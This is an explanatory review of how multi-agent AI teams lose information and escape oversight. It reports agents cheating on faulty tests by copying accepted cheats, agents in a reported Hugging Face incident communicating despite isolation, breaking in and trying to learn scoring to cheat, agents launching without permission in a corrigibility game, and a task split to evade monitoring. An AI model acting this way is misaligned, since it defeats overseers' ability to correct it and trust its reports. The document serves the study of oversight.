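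Suppose five worker agents each interpret a different unclear entry in a tennis club's old records, and each picks a reading that is 80 per cent likely to be right. If they report only their choices, the lead agent receives five readings that look like established facts. Assuming their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Someone reading the lead's report can't see this uncertainty, although each worker could have flagged its own entry as unclear.

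Even a warning that stays in the summary can lose its force. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied 1,296 simulated office tasks in which a reviewer had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. A model then wrote a handoff for an executor, which chose an action without seeing the original records:

| How the handoff treated the reason to stop | No longer binding | Forbidden action |
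|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Worked it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Followed repeated descriptions of the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Deferred responsibility for it | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In one example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality to complete later. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

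Checking only the final action can hide this damage. Sun and colleagues replayed a set of handoffs that led to forbidden actions 85.2 per cent of the time. Telling the executor to check for authorisation reduced this to 1.6 per cent, but the reason to stop had still lost its binding force in 95.3 per cent of the handoffs. Another agent that relied on the same records without that instruction could still take a forbidden action. Restoring the full warning reduced forbidden actions to zero. In a related test, adding only an explicit label to stop also reduced them to zero, whereas adding only the unmet condition left the rate at 73.4 per cent.

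The rates don't show how often real handoffs weaken warnings, because the researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the handoffs. They also instructed the executor to trust the handoff and not to treat mere caveats as reasons to stop. The experiment tested only handoffs between agents, and a person receiving the same report might have asked about a missing approval.

### Requirements that no agent owns

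In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson was concerned with moral responsibility, but teams of agents have a similar practical problem when a requirement applies to the whole job and no agent is assigned to meet it.

Suppose the tennis club asks that members not see one another's phone numbers. The storage worker saves the numbers because the club needs them. The page worker displays everything the storage code returns, and the rules worker deals only with times. If the lead leaves the privacy requirement out of all three briefs, every worker can follow its instructions and the website will still publish the numbers.

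The usual checks won't catch the omission because they start from the same briefs. The component tests don't cover privacy, and a reviewer that compares each part with its brief finds nothing wrong. A monitor has nothing to flag because the agents are doing their assigned work. A person might notice the omission, but only by comparing the finished program with the original request instead of relying on the lead's report. A developer can reduce the risk by listing every requirement in that request and assigning each one to an agent and to a test of the merged program.

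*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) argues that divided authority can also hide misconduct. When several agents share authority for a decision, they can shift blame and scatter the records, so no single action shows what went wrong.

The closest measurement is the 60.8 per cent rate of forbidden actions when handoffs deferred responsibility for a problem, the highest rate in that experiment. But an agent had already identified the requirement, so the experiment doesn't show how often a lead fails to assign a requirement or how often reviewers notice the omission.

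### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Testing agents individually for safety has the same weakness as testing components individually. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that safety properties often don't carry over from agents to groups. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone.

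One of Anderson's examples is a hacking group that used Claude for a spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harmful purpose behind the separate tasks. Although the hackers divided the work deliberately, the monitoring had the same weakness as checks that miss accidental losses of information.

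Anderson also cites *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), which proves that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. An agent is corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off.

In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, scrap it, or ask a human manager to decide. The manager knows what the campaigns are worth but sometimes makes mistakes, and would approve a single campaign worth 1 unit only 73 per cent of the time. An agent that asks therefore benefits from the manager's knowledge but risks a wrong decision.

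Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the other campaign is off, asking is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48, so both agents are corrigible on their own. In general, an agent with such beliefs asks if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where μ is the value it expects, σ is its uncertainty, and β measures how error-prone the manager is. Here σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5, just above 0.48.

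Now suppose both campaigns can run. They share a budget, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects the other's campaign to lose 0.48. The table gives the value that agent 1 expects, followed by the value that agent 2 expects:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

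If both agents ask, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without permission instead. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10) than by asking (0.03). Once agent 2 launches, agent 1 still does better by launching (−0.10) than by asking (−0.18). Both therefore launch, although both would expect a better result if they both asked, because an agent that asks risks that the manager might run only the other campaign.

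The problem disappears if the joint value is the sum of the two campaigns' values. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility then carries over to a group of any size. But even a small interaction can change this. Suppose an agent expects its campaign to be worth 0.40, below the limit of 0.5, and running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other campaign is running, the agent's own campaign adds 0.55, so the agent no longer asks. As with the ten-part program, checking the members separately is enough only if nothing important depends on how they interact.

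The result concerns idealised agents, not language models. The two agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and have fixed beliefs. In the advertising example, each agent is corrigible on its own only because of a difference of 0.01. The proof shows that individually corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible, but it can't show how often this would happen in real teams.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar point about safety, that two agents can each be safe on every input but unsafe when they exchange messages. The paper treats a whole system of agents as one bigger agent. The corresponding check would cover the team's combined behaviour, as Anthropic's monitor did for the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

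### Cheating that spreads

Experiments on cheating provide direct evidence that tests of single agents can miss how agents behave in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that correct code always failed because one test expected a wrong answer. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected.

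In the team conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
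| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, almost always rejected | 34% |

A developer who tested this model on its own would conclude that it rarely cheats, but in a team, one accepted cheat could change the behaviour of nearly every agent that saw it.

The AI reviewer checked individual submissions very well, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it then cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents take both permission and a working method from the record. Rejection removes only the permission, which could explain why it helped only partly. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

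Some of the cheating had a cause other than teammates. In teams with an empty record, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents without teammates cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence. Team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases when it was left out.

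Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

A warning from an honest agent worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were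 39 and 32 per cent.

The effect depends strongly on the model. Seeing an accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

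### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored so they could cheat on it.

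The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation's scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, according to Greenblatt's 2026 summary.

The incident is weak evidence that coordination losses escape checks, because the agents coordinated when they were not meant to. They shared discoveries, divided the work and achieved things none of them could have alone. In Steiner's terms, they overcame some of the process loss that OpenAI intended to impose by isolating them.

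OpenAI had also switched off some of its monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that monitors reading the agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If so, a monitor that reads agents one at a time might have been enough to warn of the intrusion, which counts against the argument that such checks miss what happens between agents.

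That estimate comes from tests run after the event, when OpenAI already knew what to look for. The think tank cep objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that being able to detect misconduct in one agent's reasoning is not the same as raising useful alarms across millions of runs.

Some warnings did reach people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI adds that in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. This loss of information between people, more than anything the agents did, resembles the way doubts disappear as reports are passed up.

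### Which links have researchers measured?

The argument that integration losses lead to missed oversight has several links, and the evidence for them varies:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents that can each write their own part still produce programs that fail | Measured by Khatua and colleagues in pairs of coding agents |
| Agents' own tests miss faults that harm later work | Measured by Cuadron and Gupta in agents working one after another |
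| Reviewer agents miss many faults | Measured by Cuadron and Gupta and Song, but not for faults between agents |
| Warnings lose force in handoffs | Measured by Sun and colleagues in artificial tasks; inferred for reports to people |
| Requirements that no agent owns escape every check | Inferred |
| Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together | Proved for idealised agents; measured by Vaid for cheating |
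| Teams with more integration loss also escape oversight more often | Inferred |

The last link matters most for safety. Researchers could test it by planting faults inside parts and between them in the same projects, then comparing how many of each kind the tests, reviewers, monitors and people find. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as open questions how errors spread through teams and under what conditions teams amplify or dampen them.

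Some integration losses are easy to notice once people use the result, as the tennis club would when its members could no longer book a court. Poor coordination can also limit the harm that agents do together. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents blocked others' work and ignored their requests to pause. Better coordination tools would reduce losses in legitimate projects, but they could also help agents working together against their developers' wishes.

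## Can a failure be traced to the agent or handoff that caused it?

When a run fails, a developer wants to know which agent, step or handoff to fix. Researchers call this search failure attribution. They usually define the cause with a counterfactual test: would the run have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at this step? Several steps may pass the test, so by convention the cause is the earliest of them. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a formula that amounts to

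i* = min { i : correcting step i makes the run succeed }

Step i* is the decisive error, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent.

### A short trace

Here is the mix-up between hours and minutes in the tennis program as a trace:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead | Assigns storage and rules; the existing code uses hours | Nothing to correct |
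| 2 | Storage worker | Switches to minutes but reports only that storage is finished | Yes |
| 3 | Rules worker | Starts from the old code and rejects lengths above 2 without asking about the unit | Yes |
| 4 | Page worker | Connects the booking form to the merged code | Nothing to correct |
| 5 | Lead | Tries to book one hour, and the program refuses | No, the fault is already there |

The error becomes visible three steps after its cause. A developer who traces back from the refused booking first finds the rules worker's line, which would be correct if the unit were hours. Both workers share responsibility, because the storage worker should have announced the change and the rules worker should have checked the unit. Either correction would have prevented the failure, but the convention assigns it to the storage worker because step 2 came first. A benchmark would therefore mark a diagnosis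 of step 3 as wrong, even though it leads to a working repair.

The decisive error often comes well before a run ends. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a collection of 578 failed runs on multi-step questions, in which the decisive error came on average at about the sixth of thirteen turns.

### How accurate is attribution?

The Who&When benchmark, introduced in 2025, measures how well language models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 failed runs, and experts agreed on one responsible agent and one decisive step for each. A hand-built team with an orchestrator produced 58 of the runs, with up to 130 steps each. Automatically assembled teams produced the other 126, which average about nine steps.

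The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The guessing, 2025 and backward-tracing figures come from Liao and colleagues. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and three recent Claude models. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Chinese models and trained a small one.

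| | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12 | 4 | 29 | 19 |
| One reading of the whole log, 2025 method | 48 | 5 | 60 | 16 |
| Five Chinese models, October 2026 | 47–60 | 3–12 | 45–68 | 11–22 |
| GPT-5.6 and Claude models, October 2026 | 57–82 | 25–39 | 57–67 | 43–52 |
| Small model trained for attribution | 68 | 29 | 62 | 45 |
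| Tracing backwards from the symptom, with GPT-4o | 74 | 33 | 67 | 50 |

The 2025 method often named the right agent, but in short logs it found the right step less often than guessing would. By late 2026, the best results identified the right step in roughly half of short logs and a third of long ones. Zheng and colleagues tested on only about half of the benchmark. Their best result on long logs, 39 per cent, is 11 correct answers out of 28, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The GPT and Claude models ran under a different set-up from the Chinese ones, so the gap between the two groups can't be attributed to the models alone.

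### Reading the log

The simplest method gives a model the whole log and asks which agent and step caused the failure. The model can also read the log one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half contains the error. Small changes to the prompt can affect accuracy. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps and added a short version of the human annotators' instructions. GPT-4o's step accuracy on long logs rose from 6 to 24 per cent when it was also given the correct answer to the task.

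A model that reads a log to find the cause of a failure may pick a mistake that did no harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that existing methods often pick small deviations, such as formatting errors, that later checks could correct. Long logs also exceed the context window, so *SAFARI* gives the model tools for searching the log and a memory to store what it finds.

Liao and colleagues' method goes backwards from the symptom:

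1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible.
2. It turns the log into a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It follows the graph back from the symptom, then forward again, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. It picks up to four suspects and asks a model whether correcting each would have prevented the failure.

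In the tennis trace, this would lead from the refused booking to the rule at step 3, and from there to the length that the storage code supplied. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on short logs fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The model only judges what would have happened with the correction, and nobody runs the correction to check.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models' internal activations contain more information about which step caused a failure than their written answers show. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of seven small models. On short logs, the probes identified the right step in 37 to 48 per cent of cases, while the same models' best written answers were right in 11 to 24 per cent. However, the probes were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, unlike the prompted models, so they could have gained some of their advantage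 by learning where in a log decisive errors usually occur.

### Replaying a run with one step corrected

Replay tests the counterfactual by actually running it. Ma and colleagues split a log at each point where the team made a new plan. For each part, a model identifies a step that may have caused the failure and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to a worker. The system restores the state before that step, inserts the new text and lets the team continue. This made 18 per cent of failed runs succeed on one set of web and research tasks, 28 per cent on another, and 49 per cent on mathematics problems with a different team. On the web and research tasks, replay confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the suspected causes and left the rest undecided.

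When a failed run succeeds after a correction, it may have succeeded by chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Repair or Resample?* with 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks. Their software saves every request to a model or tool along with the response. To replay a run, it restarts the team and returns the saved responses, checking that each new request matches the saved one. At the chosen step it applies the correction, and from then on the agents make live calls to models and tools.

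Complete reruns reproduced the original failure 68 per cent of the time, and replays 81 per cent. About a fifth of the replays did not fail in the same way, even after an identical beginning, so the counterfactual test gives a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose 20 per cent of continuations succeed without a correction and 70 per cent succeed with it. A single success is weak evidence that the correction helped, because a continuation with a useless correction would also succeed one time in five.

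Luck doesn't explain most of the repairs, though. One targeted correction rescued 20.1 per cent of the runs (about 108), while up to three complete reruns, including some guided by criticism of the failed answer, rescued at most 6.9 per cent (about 37). Replay works only if the developer can restore the files, websites and accounts that the agents changed.

### Planting faults

Researchers can cause a failure deliberately so that they know its source. To build *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, they replayed successful runs exactly up to some step and then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed. The inserted errors include faults in reasoning, planning, checking and coordination.

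*AgenTracer* used planted faults and corrected replays to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18 points.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In Su and colleagues' comparison, the five Chinese models found the right step in 53 to 72 per cent of runs in Who&When Pro, which has planted faults, but in only 3 to 22 per cent of those in Who&When, which has natural ones. The gap could also have other causes, because the tasks differ and Who&When Pro includes single agents. Still, developers shouldn't expect a model to find the natural failures of an agent team as reliably as it finds planted faults.

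### Comparing many runs

A developer who can run the same task repeatedly can look for steps that occur mainly in failed runs. Suppose the tennis team attempts its program 20 times. The storage worker switches to minutes in 8 runs, and 7 of those fail, compared with only 1 of the other 12, so the switch is the most likely cause.

However, the comparison misses the rules worker's share of the fault. If that agent never asks about units, the omission occurs in all 20 runs and can't distinguish failures from successes. Comparing runs identifies only what varied between them, which may not be what most needs fixing.

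Liao and colleagues note that such repeated runs are expensive. A cheaper method is to learn from existing records what successful runs look like and flag departures from them. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trained a tracer on 103 successful runs and no failures. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such a filter passed suspicious parts of the log to a language model, which improved accuracy by 11.2 per cent in identifying the responsible agent and 7.7 per cent in identifying the responsible step. An unusual step can be harmless, so the language model still has to judge whether it caused the failure.

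### Does it help to know who talks to whom?

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 851 traces from the MAST collection to test whether knowing a team's communication structure helps a model diagnose the team's failures. Some teams passed work down a chain, some had a central agent that directed the rest, and some had all agents read from a shared pool of messages.

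The types of failure differed between structures far more than chance would explain. Chains lost information at handoffs, and centralised teams had more trouble with checking. In shared pools, later agents reinterpreted what earlier ones had meant.

Liu and colleagues then gave a model the trace along with the team's structure, how often each failure occurs in such teams, and a short description of typical problems. They scored the diagnoses with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 14 failure modes. F1 combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that the model detects, and a perfect score is 1.

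| | Trace only | Trace and structure |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, MAST traces | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| GPT-5.4, MAST traces | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Small model, planted faults | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.4, planted faults | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The small model's score on the MAST traces doubled, almost reaching what GPT-5.4 scored without the extra information. The small model scored 0.346 when software had to infer the team's structure from the messages, which the software did correctly for 94 per cent of traces. A team's structure rarely changes, so the software needs to infer it only once. Liu and colleagues project that, for 1,000 traces, this approach would cost about 6 per cent as much as using GPT-5.4 each time.

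The doubling probably overstates what structure contributes. Each framework in the MAST traces has only one structure, so information about centralised teams is in effect information about one product. The failure rates in the prompt came from an earlier release of the same collection, so the small model could have improved by reporting the failures that are common there. It gained only 0.017 on planted faults, which came from other systems. The method also identifies the type of failure but not the agent or step responsible, though it can help a developer decide where to look. The developer would start with the handoffs in a chain and with the lead's checks in an orchestrator team.

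### Warnings before an error begins

Attribution normally starts after a run has failed. Pitre and colleagues used their catalogue of failed debates to train a detector that gives a warning one round before an error begins. It never reads the messages. It looks only at whether the agents disagree, how their answers change and how confident they say they are. The table shows results for 304 debates:

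| Error | Warnings that were right | Errors with a warning | Accuracy, compared with never warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 60% | 69% | 66%, up from 56% |
| Not recovering from a disagreement | 52% | 70% | 58%, up from 55% |
| Not recovering after an agent has no answer | 88% | 74% | 89%, up from 69% |

The detector is useful when an agent has no answer but barely useful for disagreements. The paper's introduction claims very high recall, meaning that the detector misses few errors, but it missed 26 to 31 per cent of them. Simple rules missed as few as 2 per cent, but only by raising an alarm on nearly every debate.

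A run can also succeed despite a correct warning. Agents agreed too early in 71 per cent of failed debates and in 20 per cent of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues suggest responses, such as checking the evidence before the agents settle on an answer, but did not test whether acting on a warning prevents failure.

### Is there a single culprit?

The counterfactual test can yield one cause, several or none. In the tennis trace it yields two. If the finished website also published members' phone numbers, no single correction would make the run succeed, so by definition it would have no decisive error.

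Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the labels of 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. In five, the fault lay in coordination. In one of these five, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

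GPT-5 matched the label in 7 per cent of the uncertain cases and 53 per cent of the clear ones. Uncertain labels therefore make models look worse than they are, but GPT-5 was still wrong about nearly half of the clear cases.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the models' poor results come from the benchmarks, not from a lack of ability. Three experts were asked to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16 per cent were marked by all three, and 56 per cent were marked by just one. Luan and colleagues found much more agreement with a narrower question. They asked three annotators for the earliest step that the evidence showed a developer could act on, and all three chose the same step in 74 per cent of runs.

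Experts can apparently agree on where to start a repair while disagreeing about the full set of things that went wrong. Their agreement on the earliest step doesn't make it the only cause. In the tennis trace, three annotators who follow the rule of choosing the earliest step to repair would all choose the storage worker, and none would record the rules worker's omission.

A label for an interface fault is therefore best read as one place where a repair would have worked. The best repair may not be at any step in the trace. If the lead had required a separate type for minutes, the compiler would have caught the mismatch whichever worker caused it. A ranked list of plausible causes, which In and colleagues recommend, would include both workers. Who&When and Who&When Pro label agents and steps, so scores on them don't measure how often a method finds a faulty handoff.

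To trace a failure to a handoff, a developer also needs to know what the receiving agent saw. A log of outputs shows that the rules worker wrote a limit of 2, but the developer needs a log of its inputs to check whether anyone had told it about minutes. Many logs leave out the context that each agent saw, but the benchmark TraceElephant includes it at every step.

### What tracing costs, and which checks repay it

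Developers have to keep logs of every run because they don't know in advance which will fail. Saving the complete input at every turn can make these logs large because agents reread their accumulated context each time, but saving only what is new at each turn avoids most of the repetition.

Reading a log takes people a long time, but a model can do it for a few cents or less. Experts in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for a long log and 14 for a short one, or 346 hours in total. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the cheaper Chinese models in Su and colleagues' comparison, diagnosed all 184 Who&When runs for $3.55, about two cents each. The small model that Su and colleagues trained diagnosed the same runs for $0.16 and named the right agent more often on long logs.

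Tracing a single failure by replay can take far more steps than the original run. Suppose a run takes 100 steps and a developer has four possible causes to test around step 40. Testing each with five replays means repeating the last 60 steps 20 times, for a total of 1,200 steps, or twelve times the length of the original run.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends mainly on how often it prevents a loss. A check pays for itself if

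p · d · L > c

where p is the probability of a fault, d the chance that the check leads to a repair, L the cost of a fault that gets through, and c the cost of the check, including false alarms. With invented values of 0.2 for p, 0.5 for d, 200 for L and 5 for c, the check saves 20 units for every 5 it costs. If a better model reduces p to 0.02, the same check saves only 2 units and is no longer worthwhile. A developer might still keep it for rare faults that would do great harm, as with the monitoring of the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

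The best evidence favours targeted repair over rerunning the whole task. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, making one correction and then running only part of the task rescued almost three times as many runs as repeating the whole task up to three times. Testing finished work also helps, as when Cuadron and Gupta told agents that their code had failed and gave them one chance to repair it. The evidence for stacking reviewers is weaker because Cursor did not measure their effect separately. None of these studies compares the full cost of logging, testing and replay with the value of preventing failures.
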